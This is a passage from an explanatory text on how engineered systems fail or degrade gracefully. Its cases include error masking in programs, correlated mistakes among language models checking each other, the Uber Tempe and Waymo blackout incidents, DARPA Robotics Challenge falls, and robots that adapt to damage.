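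Random edits were a poor source of independent versions too. Schulte and colleagues put 15 known bugs into a program, then collected edited versions that passed the ordinary tests and happened to fix one of the bugs. Ten such versions, chosen at random, fixed an average of only 1.7 different bugs between them, which is better than ten copies of the same fix but far fewer than ten independent fixes would cover.

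### Errors that fade before they reach the output

Many operations give the same result for different inputs, so a wrong value can disappear as a program runs. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a program that should add 2 to a positive number and return the remainder after division by 4, but mistakenly multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2.

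| Input | Correct calculation | Faulty calculation | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6, remainder 2 | 12, remainder 0 | no |
| 5 | 7, remainder 3 | 15, remainder 3 | yes |

The faulty program gives wrong answers for every positive even number but correct ones for every positive odd number, so a tester who tried only 1, 3, 5 and 7 would find nothing wrong. Similarly, MYCIN tolerated rounded weights because many lists of suspected organisms led to the same drug.

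Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how quickly errors fade in ten programs that calculate Fibonacci numbers. Almost ten million times, he replaced an intermediate value with a random one while a program was running. The output did not change in 99.7 per cent of cases. The chance that an error survived fell exponentially with the number of nested operations between it and the output, by a factor of 100 over roughly 14 to 23 operations. Some errors disappeared when the program multiplied them by zero. Most of the others disappeared at a function that returned its default value with or without the error.

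A computer evolved these programs over 1,000 generations with no limit on their size, and they grew to as many as 131,159 elements for a task that a person can program in a few lines. In the smallest, with 771 elements, 7.5 per cent of the errors changed at least one output, compared with about 0.1 per cent in several of the large ones. The 99.7 per cent figure is therefore good evidence of how errors fade in deeply nested calculations, but a poor estimate for software that people wrote. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* gives a closer estimate because it concerns an image-processing program in C. More than 53 per cent of the edited versions compiled and produced identical output, and almost no change more than 30 function calls deep had any visible effect. According to *Software is Not Fragile*, up to 89 per cent of single edits that compile also run without error, though the program may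 still give a wrong answer.

The effects of real programming errors fade much less. Jahangirova and colleagues studied 386 real bugs from six Java projects and compared the faulty and corrected versions as they ran, aiming for about 1,000 executions per bug.

| Errors | Where the researchers looked for an effect | Share that faded |
|---|---|---|
| 386 real bugs | Output of the faulty method | 0% |
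| 1,125 artificial edits | Output of the faulty method | 3.7% |
| 132 real bugs | Output of the whole program | 11.4% |

(A method is a small unit of code within a program.) The real bugs came from a public collection of faults that developers had found and fixed. Bugs whose effects nearly always fade are less likely to enter such a collection, so these figures may be too low for bugs in general. In earlier studies of C programs, the share ranged up to 78 per cent, but the highest figure came from only 12 faults. No single rate is yet known to hold for hand-written code, and the results depend heavily on whether the errors were real and where the researchers looked.

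Fading keeps a program working despite its mistakes, but it also hides those mistakes from testers. Jahangirova and colleagues compare such errors to unexploded mines that a slight change in conditions can set off. The conversion in Ariane's guidance software was likewise harmless on every Ariane 4 flight that used it, and each success gave the engineers another reason not to change it.

### Language models as checks on one another

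Multi-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, mainly because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program because language models have made code so cheap. Developers also use one model to check another's answers. Both practices assume that the models' errors are independent, the same assumption Knight and Leveson tested with programs written by students.

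In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

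The 60 per cent figure describes which mistakes two models make when both are wrong. A checker's value also depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong and that the system accepts an answer if they agree.

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 33% | 1.3% |
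| Correlated errors | 10% | 60% | 6% |

Even in the second row, the check removes 70 per cent of the first model's wrong answers, so it may still be worth having. But more than four times as many errors get through as would be expected if the two models' errors were independent. The size of the effect may also be different in code review, which is very different from answering multiple-choice questions because the model has to find a mistake instead of choosing an answer.

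Running the code against tests is a different kind of check because the computer does not share the models' misconceptions, though the person or model that writes the tests may. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight versions of a program in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the joint failures. They suggest that testers forget the same cases as programmers. For example, a tester who overlooks the 180-degree angle will not write a test for it.

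## Automated cars in situations their designers left out

Uber's engineers knew that pedestrians sometimes cross the road away from a crosswalk, and the company trained its test-car operators to watch for them. Its software made no provision for such people, and in March 2018 a test car hit and killed one in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo's driverless taxis did have a rule for traffic signals that had lost power, but many of them still came to a standstill during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Both companies' cars combine learned and hand-written software with human helpers, so we need to ask where each failure began.

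### The written scope and the planned fallback

Developers of automated cars specify an operational design domain, which is the range of speeds, road types, areas and environmental conditions in which the system should work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Tempe crash, describes Uber's domain in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It covered driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, on urban and rural roads but not highways, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. Operators could switch the system on only on a mapped route, but they had to judge the weather for themselves.

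The planned fallback is a minimal risk condition, which Arizona's rules define as a low-risk mode in which the car reaches a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, after a failure leaves the system unable to do all the driving. A car that does this is fail-safe in the automotive sense. Arizona required it only in cars with nobody inside. Uber's car had an operator, who was its main fallback. If the car was about to leave the mapped area, it sounded an alert, then slowed gradually if the operator did not take over.

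Neither provision helped in Tempe. The domain listed roads, speeds and weather, but not what other people on the road might do. The automatic slowdown depended on a trigger such as the edge of the map. On the night of the crash, the car was driving on a dry, lit road along a route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and it recorded no sensor or system failure. By the formal definition, it was within its design scope until impact.

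### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles per hour. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

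| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
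| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It could not calculate speed or direction from the one remaining position, so it usually predicted that the object would not move. If the new classification lasted, the software applied the goal for that class and predicted travel along the lane. Its predictions therefore alternated between no movement and travel along the lane, and never included the woman's actual path straight across the road.

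At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The software then began what Uber called action suppression, in which it held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car did not alert the operator when this pause began. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour.

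### What people had written

Ranney, who worked on Uber's simulations, describes the company's self-driving software in *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, a talk for software developers. The software was a chain of modules. Perception consisted mostly of models trained on scenes in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Prediction combined hand-coded algorithms with learned models. A planning module then chose the car's path and enforced traffic laws and speed limits.

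Prediction was therefore only partly hand-written, but the two faults that investigators found in it look like the result of human decisions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the lack of any provision for jaywalkers to the system's design.

| Failure | Module | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Never classified her as a pedestrian, and kept changing the classification | Perception | Mostly learned |
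| Dropped her earlier positions at each change | Prediction | Design decision |
| Had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Prediction | Design decision |
| Waited one second before any emergency braking | Response to hazards | Design decision |
| Did not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable | Response to hazards | Design decision |

The learned and designed faults made each other worse. If perception had steadily classified the woman as a pedestrian, the software might have predicted her path from her movement, even without assigning her a goal of crossing. The unstable classification would have mattered much less if the software had kept her earlier positions for prediction. Suppose an object is 6 metres from the car's lane and has moved 1.5 metres towards the lane in each of the last two seconds. At that speed it will reach the lane in about four seconds, whether it is a bicycle,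 a pedestrian or something the software cannot classify.

Marr's rule that poorer data should still yield part of the answer applies closely to this case. The perception system located the object and failed only to classify it consistently, but the design turned that partial uncertainty into a complete loss of the object's direction. The brittleness came from the interaction between a learned module and a hand-written one, because the rule for discarding positions worked well only if classifications were stable.

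After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. In this simulation, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have prevented the collision. Uber ran this test itself, on the same crash that had prompted the repair. The new version also included other changes, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

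Thórisson's argument from untestable states does not explain this failure, because Uber's engineers, like Ariane's, could have run a relevant test. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, and it could have staged the same situation to test the software.

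### What earlier or harder braking would have done

Uber said it had added the one-second pause because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Needless hard braking can also be dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms.

The pause was not the only obstacle to braking. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Starting from zero, it therefore needed

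7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds

to reach full permitted braking, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within these limits would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35. Uber later raised the second limit to 20, which cuts the build-up to 0.35 seconds and would have brought the speed at impact down to about 22. Removing the pause would probably have made the collision less severe without preventing it. The seconds lost in perception and prediction mattered more.

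The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash with a standard car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

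Different engineers had built Volvo's system in a different way and for a narrower job than Uber's software, so it had a better chance of working when that software failed than a copy like Ariane's spare guidance unit would have had. This is degeneracy in a hand-engineered machine, and Uber had given it up to avoid a conflict between the two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority, so that both systems could run together.

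### The operator as a fallback

The NTSB put more weight on supervision than on software, naming the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

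The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn and rarely checked the videos of them at work. The board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

A further contributing cause was Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Complacency makes a human fallback less reliable as the software improves. Suppose the software mishandles one in 10,000 pedestrians crossing the road, and an attentive operator misses one in 100 of those mistakes. Together they fail once in a million crossings. If the operator is looking away 34 per cent of the time, they fail about once in 29,000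 crossings, or about 35 times as often. (Except for the 34 per cent, these figures are invented.) MYCIN's designers also relied on people, in their case physicians, to catch the program's mistakes, but physicians had time to think about its advice.

### San Francisco: a rule that worked one car at a time

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the failures affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune (2025) cited local reports that they were blocking intersections. Waymo suspended its service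 in the city and resumed it on Sunday evening.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn, but sometimes request remote confirmation before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when its operation was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited a long time for an answer on streets that were already congested.

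Waymo's account omits how many cars stopped and how long they waited. Without those figures, we cannot calculate a success rate from the 7,000 successful crossings. It is also unclear how much of the congestion the cars caused. Waymo blames most of it on the scale of the outage. That explanation is plausible, since police officers had to direct traffic by hand and the city had advised residents to stay at home, but the company has an interest in it.

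A small rise in requests for remote help can immobilise a fleet. Suppose 500 cars share 20 remote assistants, who each take half a minute to answer a request. The team can then handle at most 40 requests a minute. For simplicity, suppose also that the requests arrive at regular intervals.

| Driving time between one car's requests | Requests answered per minute | Cars standing still | Wait for each answer |
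|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8 | 4 | 0.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 16 | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 40 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |

When requests increase from one an hour to one every 15 minutes, the number of stationary cars rises in proportion, from 4 to 16. When requests then triple, the number rises almost nineteenfold, because the team has reached its limit and cars have to queue. A company that had seen only the first two rows would have good reason to think its system coped well with power cuts. The real situation was probably worse than the table suggests, since stationary cars can also block the ones behind them.

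The designers had provided for dark traffic signals, so the situation was within the design scope of a single car, but not of the fleet and its remote staff, who could cope only if the cars did not all need help at once. Like the programming error shared by Ariane's two guidance units, the power cut was a common cause of trouble, although no component of the cars had failed.

Some of the taxis were blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Remote staff might then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each car as a separate case.

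Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. The information about power cuts should reduce the queue, because a single update can replace many separate confirmations, but it could also remove some useful checks. Waymo has not said how often a remote assistant's answer changed what a car was about to do, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the checks provided.

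### Carrying on or stopping

Uber's car kept going without an adequate response, while Waymo's cars stopped. Stopping was a much safer error for each car and its passengers, but it was a poor result for the city because many cars stood in the street at the same time. Shutting down each car safely is therefore not enough for a taxi service to degrade gracefully, which would have meant keeping some cars moving and parking the rest out of the way. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park only as the outage went on.

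The two companies had each struck a balance between needless stops and missed hazards. Suppose that a stop costs *S*, that carrying on costs *H* if the hazard is real, and that the hazard is real with probability *p*. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > *S*

If hitting something does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, a car should stop whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1 per cent. If so many other cars have already stopped that one more does 50 times the usual harm to traffic, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. A fixed rule that is right for one car on an ordinary day can therefore be too cautious for a fleet in a blackout. Uber's rule had the opposite fault, because the software withheld emergency braking during the one-second pause however likely a collision was.

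Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, notes that the diversity of human operators gives some protection against fleet-wide failures but also makes it impossible to test every operator thoroughly. Lohn adds that handing control to a person or switching to a safe mode becomes less useful as automation increases. In Tempe, the person was present but not watching, and in San Francisco there were too few people to handle the requests.

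*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2022) gives self-driving cars as an example of systems that have no common sense to fall back on when their expertise runs out. This diagnosis fits the San Francisco case fairly well. After passing three dark signals and a street of unlit shops, a human driver would realise that there was a power cut and stop treating each junction as a separate problem. Waymo's update gives the cars that conclusion for power cuts, much as a note about fluids would have covered cholera in MYCIN, but it does not enable them to work out what is going on in the next unusual event.

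A lack of common sense explains the Tempe crash less well. Uber's staff knew that people cross roads wherever they like, and they fixed the software's omission by adding crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians and by keeping data that the software already had. Volvo's emergency braking also lacked common sense, but it would have avoided hitting the woman in most of the simulations.

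### One learned system instead of a chain

Some developers avoid hand-written links between modules by training a single network end to end. The network learns from examples of driving to turn sensor data into a path, or directly into steering and braking. It has no list of four classes and no rule that deletes an object's history when its class changes. With enough examples, it might learn to slow down for anything that moves towards its lane. But it can also learn to ignore earlier positions if they seldom made a difference in training, and there would be no written rule describing that behaviour.

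Lohn argues from experiments that the performance of learned models declines gradually as inputs move away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. This gives some indirect support to the hope that learned systems fail less abruptly. He also argues that they are far too unreliable inside their normal range. The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one image in 100. A system that processed ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent to make fewer than one error in 1,000 hours. Aviation standards allow that error rate only for functions of low importance.

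That comparison is harsh, because a car can combine many images and does not crash every time it misclassifies one. But the comparison describes the learned part of Uber's system quite well. The perception system made frequent, modest errors, such as classifying a person with a bicycle as a bicycle, and the hand-written rules turned them into a large error about where the pedestrian was going. Lohn recommends designing systems that remain reliable even though their learned components often fail.

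None of this shows that an end-to-end driver would handle unforeseen situations better than a modular one, since classifying images is a much simpler task than driving. A fair comparison would put both kinds of software in the same car, with the same sensors and a similar amount of training data, and stage situations that neither team had prepared for. It would have to count needless stops as well as collisions, because a car can avoid collisions by stopping when it doesn't need to. Companies' accident records are a poor substitute because their cars drive in different cities, at different speeds and with different amounts of human help.

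Simulation could make such tests cheaper, but the methods Ranney describes have limits. Uber could replay recorded sensor data through new software. This tested the whole chain of modules, but other road users only repeated their recorded movements. If the new software stopped the car where the old software had driven on, the recorded cars behind drove through it. Uber could also run the software in a game engine, where other road users could react. Those tests usually bypassed perception and gave the later modules a description of the scene, so they could not have revealed the unstable classifications that contributed to the Tempe crash. An end-to-end system has no separate perception module to bypass, so its developers need a simulator that generates realistic sensor data.

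Modules also made the crash easier to investigate. Uber's car had recorded each classification and predicted path, so the NTSB could identify when each part went wrong, and Uber could change individual rules. Developers can train an end-to-end network to output its detections and predictions, but its driving may not necessarily depend on those outputs. To correct a mistake, they would normally add examples and retrain the network, which can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

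## Walking robots that fell and a walking robot that adapted to damage

A two-legged robot that stops in mid-step may fall over and break, unlike a car, so designers of legged robots have fewer safe states to use when something goes wrong. Many robots fell in the June 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest held by the US Department of Defense's research agency, where 23 teams sent their robots through a mock disaster site.

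### The course and the operators

Each robot had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, use a drill, carry out a surprise task, cross either rough ground or debris, and climb stairs. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that teams had one hour for all eight tasks, using robots that carried their own power and had a deliberately poor connection to their operators. Ten teams scored more than half the points. Only three of 16 teams had done so at the earlier trials, where the robots had power cables and constant communication.

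DARPA had made the course easier than it first proposed. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, teams could put their robots in the cars before the clock started, and no rubble lay between the car and the door.

Human operators also did much of the work. They usually marked the valve or door handle in a camera image, and the robot's software then refined the position, planned the movements and kept the robot balanced. Gill Pratt, who organised the contest for DARPA, told MIT Technology Review (2015) that the robots were "mostly just puppets". His description understates what the balancing software did, but most teams had written only one plan for each task and had not planned for wide variations.

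### What made the robots fall

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues compiled the teams' voluntary accounts of what went wrong. Their own team, WPI-CMU, also competed. They don't say how many falls there were in total, but they report that most of the humanoid robots fell, that several robots with wheels or tracks fell or nearly did, and that no two-legged robot that fell got up again.

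Some falls had identifiable causes. The robot of the Japanese team AIST-NEDO fell as it came off the rough terrain because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 centimetres. On the first day, the robot of IHMC, an American research institute, fell on the stairs partly because of a programming mistake. IHMC had tried to follow excellent software practices, and tests in simulation and on a copy of the course had not revealed the mistake.

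Operators caused many of the problems. On each of the top six teams, at least one major operator error led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, so time pressure seems to have affected the operators more than the robots.

Small differences from practice also mattered. The Korean team KAIST had problems because the drill bit at the contest was slightly longer than the one it had trained with. WPI-CMU had to change settings that had worked reliably on its copy of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on its battery for the first time. These cases fit the scope claim well because the conditions were very close to the ones the designers had prepared for. But KAIST still won the contest, so small differences were not always disastrous.

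After Ariane's failure, investigators reproduced the error by simulating the correct trajectory. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation would have helped them much, because simulations leave out many physical effects, such as leaking oil, dust, heat and slight bending of the limbs. They also doubt that mathematical proofs would have helped. They ask whether robots need far more testing in varied real places, as cars get, which would be very expensive.

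### Why a fall usually ended the run

Several teams used Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. It was top-heavy, and its arms were too weak to lift it reliably, especially if it was lying on stairs or in a door frame. A fall could also do serious damage. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* shows team TRACLabs' Atlas leaking hydraulic fluid after it fell while getting out of the car.

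Teams feared such damage, which kept them from preparing for it. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* explains that developers did almost all their testing with a crane or tether to catch the robot. At the rehearsal, which did not allow safety lines, IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which had tracks on its limbs, fell and got up again during the finals, so recovery was possible with a suitable body.

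None of the robots held the stair railing or put a hand on a wall for support, as an unsteady person would, because extra support, though mechanically helpful, made the robots harder to program. WPI-CMU's program, for example, calculated the forces on the robot by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem whose number of variables depended on how many points of the body were touching something. Putting a hand on a railing changed the problem and could make the commands to the motors jump suddenly.

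WPI-CMU reduced these jumps by always including the largest possible number of contacts in the calculation and phasing each one in or out. This hand-written fix addressed brittleness at the boundary between two modes of operation, but the team did not extend it to railings and walls in time for the finals.

### Freezing before the fall, and working with one arm

WPI-CMU's robot finished both days without falling. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe the team's strategy, which was to detect a likely failure early, stop what the robot was doing, and let a remote operator take over. The detector used the capture point, the spot where a robot would have to place its foot to come to rest, corrected for outside forces such as the push of a door frame. Tracking the robot's centre of mass gave warning too late because it did not account for speed, and tracking the pressure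 under the feet gave too many false alarms.

During the drill task, the robot began to push itself over. The software froze it, and the operator moved it back into balance. In the rehearsal, a cage around its head caught on a door frame as it stepped sideways, and the software kept both feet on the ground. Freezing works because a robot with both feet down is fairly stable. It would not help a robot that was already toppling, and it requires a working connection to the operator. On the second day, the team lost that connection for at least six minutes, fortunately while the robot was standing in front of the stairs. CHIMP, another team's robot, crashed its car after losing its connection, though its team could have programmed it to stop automatically.

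Caution cost time. WPI-CMU's first run ended only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit.

The team's Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between hardware failures. The team could not repair it, so they often operated it with broken parts. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. Even so, the team had planned to use the drill with both hands, which was more reliable when both arms worked.

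Suppose, for illustration, that each forearm works 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If a two-handed method succeeds 95 per cent of the time when both arms work, its overall success rate is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 34 per cent

A one-handed method that either arm can carry out needs only one of them. Even if it succeeds just 80 per cent of the time, its overall rate is

(1 − 0.4 × 0.4) × 0.80 = 67 per cent

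The two-handed method is like the "specialist" with the high peak in the earlier example of brittleness. Whether Atlas could continue after losing a forearm depended on which plan people had written.

### Brooks's layers

Atkeson and colleagues also describe a general weakness of robots with a high-level planner and a low-level controller. The planner cannot change its plan in response to a problem that only the controller represents. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed a different arrangement almost thirty years earlier.

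Designers usually built a mobile robot's software as a sequence of stages for sensing, modelling, planning and movement, and the robot could not run until every stage existed. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the software by behaviour instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching objects, level 1 makes it wander around, and level 2 makes it look for distant places and head towards them. Each level forms a complete control system together with any levels below it, and engineers can add a new level without altering the old ones. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

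Level 0 treats every object the sonar detects as pushing the robot away, with a force inversely proportional to the square of its distance. If the total force is large, a module called Runaway moves the robot away. Another module, Collide, stops the robot if something is directly ahead.

Level 1 chooses a new heading about every ten seconds. Its Avoid module combines this heading with the force from level 0 and sends the resulting commands to the motors. Each command blocks Runaway's commands for a fixed time. If Avoid stops sending commands, the block expires and Runaway takes over again, without any part of the system having to diagnose the failure. The robot then no longer wanders but still moves away from people.

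Brooks got levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2 working, both in simulation and on a real robot. The real robot wandered around a laboratory and a computer room for a few hours without hitting anything, although the people who walked in front of it took care to move slowly. Faulty sonar readings sometimes made it choose a goal behind a wall and come to a standstill. It recovered because a module that checked for idleness started a search for a new goal, even though nobody had written a rule about goals behind walls.

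Brooks listed tolerance of broken sensors and processors among his requirements and argued that layers would help provide it, but he reported no test with a disabled component. Most of the software ran on one computer outside the robot, connected by radio, so a fault in that computer or the radio would have stopped every layer at once.

The design also protects against some failures much better than others. If Avoid kept sending bad headings instead of sending none, it would still block Runaway, leaving only Collide to prevent a collision. A fault in level 0's force calculation would affect both levels, since Avoid uses the same result. The layers therefore let the robot lose higher functions gracefully, but they make the lower ones more critical.

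### Hannibal: faults made on purpose

Hannibal, a later robot from the same laboratory, did undergo such tests. It had six legs, 19 motors and more than 60 sensors, and weighed 2.8 kilograms. Its software descended from Brooks's architecture. In *Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot*, Ferrell describes testing it by physically disconnecting and reconnecting sensors and motors.

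Each sensor had a "pain" level, which rose when its readings did not fit any plausible leg movement or conflicted with those of most of the leg's other sensors. Above a threshold, the software treated the sensor as broken and ignored it. If the readings became consistent again, the pain level fell and the software resumed using the sensor. Different kinds of sensor could all indicate that a foot had touched the ground, so the design is another example of degeneracy created by people.

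If a shoulder motor failed, the leg could no longer support the body. Adjusting how the software read that leg's sensors was not enough, and the high-level software changed the gait so the robot could walk stably on the remaining legs.

Ferrell reports that Hannibal quickly recognised and compensated for single failures, simultaneous failures, and failures that accumulated. This is better evidence of graceful degradation than Brooks could offer, and Hannibal's control system was written entirely by people. But its programmers had to write fault-detection processes for each component and decide in advance what counted as plausible behaviour. The tests covered the kinds of failure they had prepared for.

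Ferrell also considered a simpler method, in which the robot tries several gaits in turn until one works. She rejected it for hardware failures because the robot might have to try several unstable gaits first, which could be dangerous on rough terrain. Another research group later chose trial and error because engineers cannot write a diagnosis for every possible kind of damage.

### A map of gaits made before the damage

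In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues built a six-legged robot with 18 motors and a depth camera that estimated its walking speed. A gait had 36 settings, such as how far and when each leg swings, each with 21 possible values. That makes about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits, far too many for a damaged robot to search.

The researchers therefore had a computer prepare a much smaller selection. They described each gait by the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. This gives 5⁶, or 15,625, types of gait. The computer looked for the fastest gait of each type as follows:

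1. It generated 400 random gaits and tried them on a simulated, undamaged robot for five seconds each.
2. It stored the fastest gait found for each type.
3. It copied a stored gait at random and gave each of the 36 settings a 5 per cent chance of changing.
4. It simulated the new gait, measured its speed, and worked out its type from the movement of the legs.
5. It kept the new gait if it had none of that type or if the new one was faster.
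6. It repeated steps 3 to 5 until it had tried 40 million gaits, which took about two weeks.

The result was a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with its speed in simulation. Many used one or more legs very little. Such a gait is usually a poor choice for an undamaged robot, but it may work well if a leg it rarely uses breaks.

### Searching the map after the damage

When performance drops by a set amount, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it actually walks. It then corrects its prediction for that gait and for similar ones. After a single test, and ignoring a tiny allowance for measurement error, the correction for any gait *x* is

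new prediction = simulated speed of *x* + *k* × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

Here *k* is close to 1 for gaits very similar to the tested one and close to 0 for very different ones. After several tests, a statistical model called a Gaussian process combines all the corrections. The robot then adds a small bonus to the predicted speed of gaits whose speed is still uncertain, and next tests the gait with the highest total.

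Suppose the first gait should reach 0.40 metres per second, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10 with it. The table shows three other gaits, with simulated speeds invented for this example. Each differs from the tested gait only in how long one leg touches the ground. The values of *k* and the bonus are calculated from the researchers' settings.

| Difference in ground contact | Simulated speed (m/s) | *k* | New prediction (m/s) | With bonus |
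|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percentage points | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 50 percentage points | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 100 percentage points | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

One bad result has lowered the predicted speeds of similar gaits, so the robot skips them and next tries the last gait, which was the slowest of the three in simulation. It stops searching when a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait, or after 20 tests.

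### How much speed the robot recovered

The researchers tested the real robot undamaged, with four kinds of damage, and with a makeshift repair to one leg. They ran 40 trials of the method in each condition, using eight separately made maps. They compared the method with a standard hand-designed gait in which the robot moves three legs at a time.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after search (m/s) | Share of undamaged speed after search |
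|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

For the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of eight tests and 66 seconds. Most runs finished within two minutes, though the slowest 5 per cent took 134 seconds or longer. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 tests.

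If speed fell in proportion to the number of legs lost, the robot would keep 83 per cent of its speed with one leg missing and 67 per cent with two. It kept somewhat less, 66 and 53 per cent, but remained useful. The hand-designed gait lost between 79 and 88 per cent of its speed in the four cases, which closely matches the damage claim.

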